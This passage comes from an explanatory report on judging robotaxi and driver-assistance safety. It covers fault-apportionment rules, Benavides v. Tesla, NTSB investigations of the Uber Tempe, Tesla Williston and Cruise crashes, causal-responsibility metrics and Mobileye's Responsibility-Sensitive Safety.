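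| Modified, 50% bar | $0 | $0 |
| Modified, 51% bar | $0 | $50,000 |

The two modified rules give different results only when the fault is exactly equal. An even split is a natural compromise for jurors who cannot agree on who was more at fault, so such cases may not be rare.

Waymo operates under at least three of these rules. In July 2026, its service area included Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and Miami (Quartz, 2026). California has the pure rule, and Georgia's apportionment statute sets a 50% bar. Texas has a 51% bar, according to *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022). In March 2023, Florida's legislature replaced the pure rule with a 51% bar for most negligence cases.

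If the company had 30% of the fault, it would owe the driver $30,000 in Los Angeles and nothing in the other three cities. With 50%, it would owe $50,000 in every city except Atlanta, where it would owe nothing. Even a comparison within one state can go wrong, because a fall in liable crashes in Miami after 2023 might be due to Florida's new law. An evaluator therefore needs to know which rule applied to each claim.

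The way negligence law divides fault can have a large effect on a company's record. Suppose a robotaxi company has ten crashes, and in each one only the other driver is hurt and loses $100,000. The robotaxi's share of the fault is 10% in the first crash, 20% in the second, and so on up to 100%.

| Rule | Crashes for which the company is liable | Total it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative negligence | 10 | $550,000 |
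| Modified, 51% bar | 6 | $450,000 |
| Modified, 50% bar | 5 | $400,000 |
| Contributory negligence | 1 | $100,000 |

A company that moved this fleet from California to Georgia would halve its count of liable crashes with the same software. Real crashes would not be spread so evenly. If the robotaxi's share of fault were usually small, as it seems to be for Waymo, the gap between the pure rule and the others would be wider.

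The count also depends on who got hurt. In the 30/70 crash, a passenger in the speeding car would normally have no share of the fault, so the bars would not apply and the passenger could claim against the robotaxi company in all four cities, even where the driver could not. If nobody else was hurt and the robotaxi was empty, the company might appear only as a claimant, seeking 70% of the cost of the damage to its car from the driver.

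Recording the percentages would avoid some of these problems, but each party's percentage depends on how badly the other party behaved. If a robotaxi makes the same bad turn in front of a driver who is slightly over the speed limit and then in front of a drunk driver doing twice the limit, its share will probably be smaller in the second crash, even though its driving was no better. The percentage is also a judgement about blame, not a measurement of causal contribution, for which researchers have proposed separate formal definitions. And courts never assign percentages for most crashes, because the parties settle or nobody sues.

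A count of liable crashes can still be useful within one state. If a fleet has fewer liable crashes per mile than human drivers under the same rule, and the people injured are similarly likely to make a claim, the fleet probably breaches its duty less often or less badly. If the fleet and the human drivers are in different states, the difference could come entirely from the law.

### Why meeting the standard does not limit harm

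In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Negligence law gives people a reason to be careful, since they can avoid paying damages by meeting the standard of care. But once they meet it, they have no legal reason to do less of the activity, however much harm it still causes.

His argument can be written in a few lines. Let z be the number of miles someone drives, u(z) the benefit to the driver, x the cost of care per mile, and L(x) the expected harm to others per mile, which falls as care rises. The net benefit to society is

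W = u(z) − z[x + L(x)].

The best level of care, x*, minimises the cost of care plus the remaining harm, x + L(x). The best mileage is the point at which one more mile is worth what it costs everyone, so u′(z) = x* + L(x*). If the courts set the standard of care at x*, a driver who meets it pays for the care but not for the remaining harm, and keeps driving until u′(z) = x*. If each extra mile is worth less than the one before, that means driving more than is best for society.

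Under strict liability, a driver has to pay for the harm whether or not anyone was careless. The driver therefore takes the expected harm, L(x), into account and chooses the right levels of both care and mileage. Shavell showed that the same reasoning applies to a company whose service may injure strangers. Under negligence, the company's prices do not include the harm that remains after reasonable care, so customers buy too much.

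Suppose that a robotaxi driven with reasonable care still causes an average of 5 cents of harm to others per mile, and that the company gains 2 cents per mile by letting empty cars circulate between fares. Under negligence law the company doesn't pay for that harm, so it will let the cars circulate, although every mile costs other people more than the company gains. If it had to pay the 5 cents, it would park them. The company would not be legally at fault in either case, but making it pay would lead to fewer injuries. Fleet size matters here because Waymo is growing quickly. It had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

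Whether fewer robotaxi miles would be safer depends on what those miles replace. In Shavell's basic model, L(x) is the harm from the activity itself, with no credit for other harm it prevents. If a robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a human who would have caused 15 cents of harm, it reduces harm by 10 cents, and making robotaxis more expensive could increase injuries. If it replaces a train journey or adds a trip that nobody would otherwise have taken, the robotaxi's 5 cents of harm is mostly extra. An evaluator has to know what the miles replaced and cannot learn that from any finding of fault.

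Strict liability also has a weakness, because victims who always receive full compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure to danger. Shavell proved that where both sides affect the risk, no liability rule gives both of them the right incentives for how carefully to act and how much of the activity to do. His result shows why a perfect negligence record is a poor measure of total harm. Because the negligence standard is a threshold, two companies that both meet it can differ greatly in the harm that remains, per mile and in total.

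### Product liability and defective designs

People injured by a car's software can also sue its manufacturer for selling a defective product. In many US states this is a form of strict liability, so the court looks at the condition of the product and the claimant does not have to show that anyone at the company was careless. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group that supports Tesla in the case described below, says the policy makes manufacturers pay in some cases even if they were not at fault.

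This version of strict liability is narrower than Shavell's, because the claimant must prove a defect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), also filed for Tesla, sets out the two tests Florida courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in another foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving out that design made the product not reasonably safe. Florida law judges the design by what was known and possible when the company made the product.

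The risk-utility test resembles negligence in practice, since liability under both depends on whether a reasonable precaution was missing. Like negligence, it also lets a manufacturer whose design passes the test avoid paying for the harm that the design still causes, so the manufacturer has little reason to count that harm when deciding how many cars to sell.

In a product case, a jury can also assign a company a percentage of "fault" even if the company was not negligent. In Daly v. General Motors, the Supreme Court of California extended comparative negligence to strict product liability, so juries there can divide responsibility for the harm between a careless driver and the maker of a defective car. An evaluator should therefore record whether a finding rested on negligence or on a defect, instead of counting both as "at fault".

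### Benavides v. Tesla

A company can bear less than half the fault for a crash and still owe substantial damages, as a recent Florida case shows. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is supervised driver assistance, so McGee was supposed to be watching the road, but he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, Electrek reported. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died, and he was severely injured.

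In August 2025 a jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). If those amounts are 33% of the total, the jury valued the losses at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

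The victims had no share of the fault, so no fault-based bar on recovery could apply to them. If McGee had been injured and sued under a rule like Texas's, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing. Tesla would then have had no liability, even though the car, software and drive were the same.

The case against Tesla went to trial only on strict liability, so the jurors did not find that the company had been negligent in the ordinary sense. The claimants argued that the car's warnings were inadequate and that its design was defective in three ways: it did not prevent drivers from using Autopilot on roads like that one, use a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, or brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. The punitive award is harder to separate from fault. According to Washington Legal Foundation, Florida law allows punitive damages only with clear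 and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and the Foundation argues that there was none here.

Tesla (2025) argued in a motion after the verdict that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. McGee had ignored warnings and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that the three features were not standard at the time. These are serious arguments against liability, but they do not show that a better design would have been useless. The jury could accept that McGee was reckless and still think that a camera might have detected in time that he was looking for his phone.

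The Chamber also argues that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars brake for nonexistent hazards and be hit from behind. Those would be provoked crashes, so a manufacturer could reduce its liability for crashes like McGee's by adding a feature that causes other crashes for which it is rarely liable. Whether the feature is worth adding depends on the total harm with and without it. The jury had to decide only whether the missing features made this car defective and contributed to this crash.

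Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court. Several business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). More than seven years after the crash, the finding that Tesla bore a third of the responsibility could still be overturned.

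According to Electrek, Tesla told the claimants that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. In October 2025, Judge Bloom penalised the company for violations she found "willful" and "deliberate". A jury that had never seen such data might have divided responsibility differently.

### How judges and other people divide fault between humans and machines

Someone still has to choose the percentages of fault, and experiments suggest that the choice depends partly on whether a human or a machine was driving. Rachlinski and Wistrich gave short written cases to 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, at judicial education conferences in the United States and Canada. Half read about a taxi with a human driver and half about a fully self-driving one. The same company owned the taxi in both versions, and the judges read that the two kinds of car had similar accident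 rates.

In the first study, 531 judges considered a crash in which a taxi hit a pedestrian who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the human driver's eyes or the self-driving taxi's sensors. On average, the judges assigned 52% of the fault to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human-driven one.

The legal rule made this gap more important. The judges applied a 51% bar, under which the pedestrian could recover damages only if the taxi bore at least half of the fault. Of the judges who read about a self-driving taxi, 67% gave it at least half, compared with 51% of those who read about a human driver. The pedestrian's chance of being paid anything was therefore nearly a third higher when the taxi was self-driving, whereas under a pure rule the difference in average shares would have raised her payment by about a fifth.

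In the second study, 436 other judges were asked to set damages for pain and suffering after the taxi company had accepted full liability. For the same injury, the average award was $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one, though the median was $100,000 in both groups. The averages differed because fewer judges awarded nothing against the self-driving taxi (6%, compared with 13% for the human-driven one) and very large awards against it were somewhat more common. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, many of them because they wanted more information.

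Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges are biased against self-driving cars. This is plausible, but the fault result may have another explanation. A driver dazzled by glare has made one mistake, whereas a sensor that glare can fool may be in every car in the fleet, and the company had a chance to test for it. A judge could reasonably think the company should have done more. The similar accident rates do not rule this out, because they do not show how easily the company could have prevented this crash. The damages result fits the bias explanation better, because liability was already settled and the judges only had to value the injury.

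The average share of fault that judges assigned to the human driver also varied with the driver's name, from 39% for "Brad" to 43% for "DeShawn" and 47% for "Bonnie". The self-driving taxi's average in these groups was 52%, significantly higher than Brad's and DeShawn's but not significantly higher than Bonnie's. The judges answered between 2017 and 2021, when few of them could have ridden in a robotaxi, and their views may have changed as robotaxis became more familiar.

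When a human and a machine share the driving, the pattern can reverse. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked members of the public to rate how much each party was to blame for a pedestrian's death and how much each had caused it. Each car had a main driver and a backup meant to correct mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. In some cases, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in.

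When only one of the two drivers made a mistake, people blamed that driver, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made no significant difference. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. In the second of the three studies, a fully autonomous car that hit the pedestrian had an average blame rating of 75.56. The machine's rating fell to 59.50 when it was driving with a human as backup, and to 48.51 when it was the backup. In the first study, humans' blame ratings were about 17 points higher than machines' for the same failure.

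People rated humans and machines as about equally competent, so they did not seem to be excusing the machines as less capable. The effect disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may blame manufacturers of shared-control cars too little, which would give the companies too little reason to fix their systems. The ratings came from people reading short descriptions, without a trial or jury deliberation. The ratings for each crash also did not have to add up to 100%, so they cannot be read as percentages of fault.

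The Benavides verdict is consistent with this pattern, since the jury assigned the human driver, McGee, twice Tesla's share of the fault after both had arguably failed. But it is weak evidence, because McGee's conduct was bad enough to explain the split without any leniency towards machines.

These results make it risky to compare fault shares before and after a company removes the human supervisor. People may put much of the blame for a joint failure on a supervisor who is in the car, but once the supervisor is gone, they may hold the same software to a higher standard than they would a human driver. The company's share of fault could then rise even if the car drove exactly as before.

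## Reconstructing what caused an incident

Accident investigators look for everything that had to go wrong for an accident to happen, whether or not anyone broke a legal duty, and recommend changes to prevent it from happening again. They do not divide fault as juries do. The NTSB's reports are the most thorough public investigations of automated vehicle crashes, though the agency investigates only a few road crashes each year.

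### How the NTSB investigates a crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 20 months and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

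The NTSB begins by bringing in outside organisations as "parties", because the people who built a system usually know most about it. The NTSB's *Investigation Party Form* requires parties to provide technical help, follow the agency's directions and share relevant information. Part 831 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) bars lawyers and anyone representing claimants or insurers. A manufacturer still has an interest in the result and often controls the data, so the NTSB can remove a party that breaks the rules. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, after the company publicly released information about it. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw.

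Specialist groups then gather evidence and write factual reports. In the Tempe case, one group wrote the NTSB's 16-page *Vehicle Automation Report* on Uber's system, and others covered the vehicle, the video recordings and Uber's operations. By comparing sources, investigators found mistakes they would have missed with only one. The operator said she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the software's status, but the tablet's log contained no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and her phone records showed she was streaming a television show.

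The dashcam video was misleading too. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost impossible to avoid. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found considerably better visibility than in the video.

From the software's logs, the NTSB built a timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
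|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside its path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | Classified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Found an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
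| 1.2 | 43 | Found a bicycle fully in its path and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengaged as the operator turned the wheel |

The software detected Herzberg early enough to respond, but its design kept it from responding in time. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If the car could not avoid a collision within Uber's braking limits, the software would not brake hard just to lessen the impact.

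Whether the crash was still avoidable 1.2 seconds before impact depends on how hard the car could brake. Uber capped automatic braking at 0.71 g, which was too weak to stop the car in time. Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact, and at 0.92 g it would have needed about 68 feet to stop. That margin is too small to rely on, since brakes take time to respond. But even at Uber's cap, immediate braking would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph.

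The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies thought the two systems' radars might interfere and that the brakes could not handle commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the test on its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic.

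After analysing the evidence, the NTSB adopts findings that rule out some causes, such as a mechanical fault in the car or fatigue in the operator, and identify others. The operator had looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the video showing whether they watched the road. Herzberg had broken Arizona law by crossing where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

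The NTSB then selects a probable cause from these findings and lists other important ones as contributing factors. In Tempe, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to address their tendency to trust the automation too much. Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing were also contributing factors.

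The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the Tempe crash does not mention the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian, although that failure was plainly a but-for cause of her death. The NTSB expected experimental software to fail and focused on why nothing else prevented the crash. That makes sense for choosing recommendations, but an evaluator who counted only probable causes would record the crash as a human error. The NTSB's findings and timeline are more useful for judging the system.

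The investigation ends with recommendations, each addressed to an organisation that can act on it. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety assessments from companies testing automated vehicles, and asked Arizona to review applications before allowing tests. NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to reply within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) did so on 6 March. Uber had already made several changes, including keeping an object's tracking history when its classification changed, braking to reduce the severity of unavoidable crashes and putting a second operator back in each car.

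### Why the NTSB's conclusions stay out of civil trials

Federal rules separate this process from decisions about liability. Under 49 CFR 831.4, NTSB investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties. The Tempe report quotes an older version of the rule, under which investigations do not determine anyone's "rights or liabilities". The current text, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, adds "blame".

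A separate law, 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), prohibits using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages from the accident. The NTSB's regulations apply this ban to the reports that contain its conclusions about cause. Courts have generally admitted the investigators' factual reports, so a jury might see the timeline of a crash without learning what the NTSB concluded had caused it.

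The separation probably makes companies and witnesses more willing to cooperate. It also means a company cannot fairly cite an NTSB report as clearing it of legal fault, and its critics cannot treat a contributing factor as a breach of duty. Investigators and courts can reach very different conclusions about the same crash without either being wrong.

### Three crashes with different legal and causal records

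The day after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief, who had seen the video, said Uber was probably not at fault. Police investigators later concluded that the crash would have been avoidable if the operator had been watching the road. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

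The only criminal conviction was therefore of a human, and the settlement did not decide whether Uber was at fault. A record of those outcomes would have left out the discarded tracking history, the inactive emergency brakes and the missing second operator. All three were part of Uber's testing and could have contributed to another death.

Uber's record before Tempe gave little warning either. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's test cars while they were driving autonomously since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the Uber car, including 25 rear-end crashes. Two more were vandalism. In the remaining two, an Uber car hit a bent post sticking into its lane, and an operator hit a parked car while swerving away from an oncoming vehicle.

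That 89% is almost the same as the 90% of Waymo's serious crashes that Understanding AI attributed mostly or completely to others. The two figures measure different things, and Waymo has far stronger evidence of safety from its overall crash rates. But a fleet whose safety culture the NTSB considered inadequate could produce a similar percentage, so the percentage alone is weak evidence of how well a company manages risk.

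The second crash happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph, and its driver, Joshua Brown, died. Autopilot was on, and neither Brown nor the software braked. Police charged the truck driver with a right-of-way violation for not yielding to oncoming traffic. In January 2017 NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot without identifying a safety defect. It estimated that Brown should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds before the crash.

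In its 2017 report on the crash, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which was caused by overreliance on automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system on roads it was not meant for. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to suitable roads and find better ways to check that drivers are paying attention.

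A fault record would have shown a truck driver breaking a traffic law and a Tesla with the right of way, which would have given Tesla no reason to change Autopilot. Less than two years after these recommendations, George McGee's Tesla killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Key Largo, and the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot needed the same two safeguards. The safeguards might not have saved her, but the causal investigation had identified the weakness before she died.

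In the third crash, in San Francisco in October 2023, a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian in front of a Cruise car. The most detailed public reconstruction is by Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, so it is less independent than an NTSB report. It found that the software misread the collision as an impact to the side of the car and therefore tried to pull over. The car reached more than 7 mph while the woman was underneath. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

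Cruise reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million in a settlement. The public penalties were for what the company had told regulators. In 2024 it admitted to filing a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already recalled the software in 950 cars to change what they did after a collision, and that recall is much better evidence of the system's causal contribution than the fine is.

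Recording this as one crash caused by the hit-and-run driver would omit the most important failure. The first impact, the Cruise car's impact and the dragging should be recorded as separate events, because different changes could have prevented each. The same applies whenever a system makes an injury worse after someone else starts the conflict.

### What the 94% figure measures

Supporters of automated driving often say that human error causes 94% of crashes, which suggests that software could prevent nearly all of them. The number comes from a survey in which NHTSA investigated 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators assigned each crash one critical reason, a concept also used in FMCSA's study of trucks and buses. NHTSA's 2015 summary attributes the critical reason to drivers in an estimated 94% of crashes, to vehicles in 2% and to the environment in 2%, with the rest unknown.

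The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events, and recording only that one leaves out the earlier ones. In the same summary, NHTSA warned against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. If a driver looks away for two seconds on a badly designed road and hits someone, the glance may count as the critical reason even though a safer road would also have prevented the crash. Better roads or brakes could therefore prevent far more than 6% of crashes, even if the 94% figure is correct.

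The figure also cannot show how software would drive, because it comes from a survey of human drivers. Software does not get drunk or fall asleep, but it makes mistakes that people rarely make, such as failing to recognise a woman with a bicycle as a pedestrian. To improve safety, an automated car would have to avoid the human errors without adding too many of its own.

Even the NTSB, in testimony to the Senate after the Tempe investigation, linked the large majority of the 36,560 US road deaths in 2018 directly to human error. In January 2022 its new chair, Jennifer Homendy, urged the Department of Transportation to stop using the 94% figure, and the department removed it from its website.

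### Measuring how much each factor contributed

An NTSB report lists contributing factors without measuring how much each one contributed. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this, mostly starting from the but-for test. That test only classifies each factor as a cause or not a cause. It also fails when two factors were each enough to produce the harm, because removing just one of them would not have prevented it.

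Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by allowing other facts to change as well. Let N be the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. The factor's degree of responsibility is then

1 / (N + 1).

If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, any one of the winner's voters could have changed the result by switching, so N is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before one voter could change the result, so N is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

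The degrees don't add up to a fixed total. They sum to 6 for the six winning voters in the close election and to about 1.8 for the eleven in the unanimous one.

Another approach looks at how much one road user limits another's options. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, count the moves that would let the affected person avoid a collision. They compare that number with the number there would have been if the other road user had made a default move, such as staying put or keeping a steady speed. Ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

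(safe moves under the default − safe moves in fact) / safe moves under the default.

The researchers limit scores to between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means that the other road user removed every safe move, 0 means they had no effect, and a negative score means they left more room than the default would have.

The first version of this measure worked on a grid with 17 possible moves. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extended it to continuous acceleration in any direction. In one example, a robot making a U-turn cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe options, so the robot scores 0.3. In another, a vehicle accelerates into the one ahead, which is slowing gently. The two share responsibility equally for what happens to the leading vehicle,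 but the follower has 80% of the responsibility for what happens to itself. The follower would probably be found at fault for the whole crash.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, use the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. They replace one or more road users' actions with the safest available ones and calculate how much the risk of a crash falls. They then average each road user's contribution to that reduction over every order in which the replacements could be made, and scale the results to add up to 1.

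They tested the method in a driving simulator on three scenarios based on NHTSA's catalogue of common crash types:

| Scenario | Scores |
|---|---|
| A car hits a stationary pedestrian while another car drives alongside | Striking car 1, other car 0 |
| A car making a U-turn collides with an oncoming motorcycle that has another vehicle near it | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, other vehicle 0 |
| An SUV leaving a petrol station merges into a truck on the highway | SUV 1, truck 0 |

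Each calculation took less than 90 seconds, but the scenes were simplified, with 8 to 12 road cells and every move succeeding. The researchers also had no independent measure of responsibility to check the scores against, so although the scores are plausible, the study doesn't establish whether they are right.

### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

Suppose a robotaxi and a van approach a cyclist who has ten possible moves and will take a safe one if there is one. In the first version, the robotaxi blocks five moves and the van blocks the other five, so the cyclist is hit. If either vehicle had made its default move, which blocks nothing, the cyclist would have escaped, so both vehicles' actions were necessary for the crash.

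In the second version, each vehicle blocks all ten moves. The cyclist would still have been hit if only one vehicle had behaved differently, so either vehicle's action was enough to cause the collision. The scores below are calculated as if the two vehicles were the only possible causes.

| Measure | Both necessary | Either sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
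| Reduction in safe moves | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value, scaled | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

In the first version, three of the measures each total 200%, which is correct because either driver could have prevented the whole crash. In the second version, the but-for test and the reduction in safe moves each total zero, although the two vehicles together left the cyclist no way out. George and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest measuring the responsibility of groups in such cases.

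Scaled Shapley values always total 100%, which is convenient for dividing a bill. But they are the same in both versions, even though fixing the robotaxi alone would have saved the cyclist in the first version, while in the second the van would have needed fixing too. That difference matters for prevention, so an evaluator who wants to know what a change to the system would achieve should use scores that don't have to total 100%, unlike a jury's percentages.

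The Tempe crash resembles the first version. An attentive operator would probably have prevented it, so the operator's distraction scores close to 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, as does Herzberg's decision to cross. If Volvo's 20 simulated variations are equally likely, the inactive emergency brakes score at least 0.85 (17/20). These three scores add up to nearly 300%, without counting the flaws in Uber's own software. Saying the operator was "mostly" the cause would therefore reflect only a choice to emphasise her.

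### How the scores depend on judgement

Every measure relies on a model of the event, and a reasonable change to the model can alter the result even when the facts stay the same. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. A model that ignores the order gives each child a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A model that includes the order gives Billy 0. It gives Suzy 1 if it allows for the possibility that Billy's throw misses, and 1/2 if it does not.

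The simulator study has a similar weakness. The motorcyclist received half the responsibility because the motorcycle could have stopped in time in the model. The truck received none because, according to Niu and colleagues, its only option was to stay in its lane at the same speed. Real truck drivers can often slow down for a merging car. If the model had included that option, and braking would have prevented the crash, the truck's score would have been higher.

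Investigators also have to choose what the system should have done instead. In the grid study by George and colleagues, a car moves one cell towards the car in front, which leaves the front car with five safe moves. If the rear car's default is to stay still, the front car would have had six safe moves, so the rear car's score is (6 − 5)/6, or about 0.17, and its move counts as restricting the front car. If the default is to advance two cells, the front car would have had only four, so the score is (4 − 5)/4, or −0.25, and the same move counts as making room for the front car.

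The choice of default could bring legal fault back into a measure meant to be separate from it. Anyone who follows the default scores zero for causal contribution by definition. If the default were lawful driving, a robotaxi that stopped lawfully but unexpectedly would score zero for the crash behind it, and so would the driverless shuttle that stopped in Las Vegas in 2017 before a truck backed into it. The scores could differ if the default were ordinary human driving, or the careful driver Koopman has in mind for the Santa Monica crash. Evaluators should state which default they used and show how much the score changes under at least one other.

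Hindsight also affects the choice. Once investigators know how a crash ended, they can usually find an action that would have prevented it, even if nobody had reason to take it at the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected their action to carry, given what they knew beforehand. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death but not blameworthy if the doctor had no idea the drug was dangerous. Since ignorance can come from carelessness, it may be fairer to judge the doctor by what they should have known.

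Uber cannot rely much on this defence in the Tempe case. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators had reported people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained operators to expect such crossings. The one-second pause before braking is harder to judge. It contributed to Herzberg's death, but removing it might have made the cars brake suddenly for objects that were not there, and some stops could have injured other people. Reconstructing one crash cannot show which design would have caused less harm overall.

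## Driving rules designed to keep a vehicle blameless

Courts and investigators judge a car's driving after a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines careful driving in advance, using mathematical rules that a car's software can follow on the road. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a car that would "never be part of the cause of an accident". By "cause" they mean breaking these rules, so a car could meet this goal and still be a but-for cause of a crash.

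### Why the goal was not zero crashes

No car can guarantee that nothing will ever hit it. Unless it never drives, it can't avoid every situation in which other vehicles could trap it. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, it may have other cars in front, behind and on both sides, and no way out if they close in.

Developers could instead show that serious crashes are rare by driving a very long way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and assumed that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing that would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, which is 150 times what Waymo had driven by February 2026. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, calculate that this would take 1,000 people driving day and night for 114 years.

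A billion hours of driving without causing a death could still be luck. A car that causes one death per billion hours on average has about a 37% chance of causing none in its first billion. Any change to the planning software could also introduce a new mistake, so testing would have to start again.

This is a good argument against relying on mileage to prove that deaths are extremely rare, but a weaker one against more modest claims. By the same figures, comparing a car with human drivers would take tens of millions of miles, which Waymo has already driven. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they can be measured sooner.

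Mobileye's alternative was to prove that the car follows the rules. The proof starts from five common-sense principles:

1. Leave enough room to stop behind the vehicle ahead.
2. Move into another lane only when the gap is safe.
3. Do not insist on your right of way when someone else fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where other road users may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

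Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as an interpretation of the legal duty of care. They wanted rules that matched human judgement and that engineers could verify, without making the car so cautious that it confused other drivers and blocked traffic.

### The minimum following distance

The first principle becomes a formula for the gap that a car must keep behind the one in front.

| Symbol | Meaning |
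|---|---|
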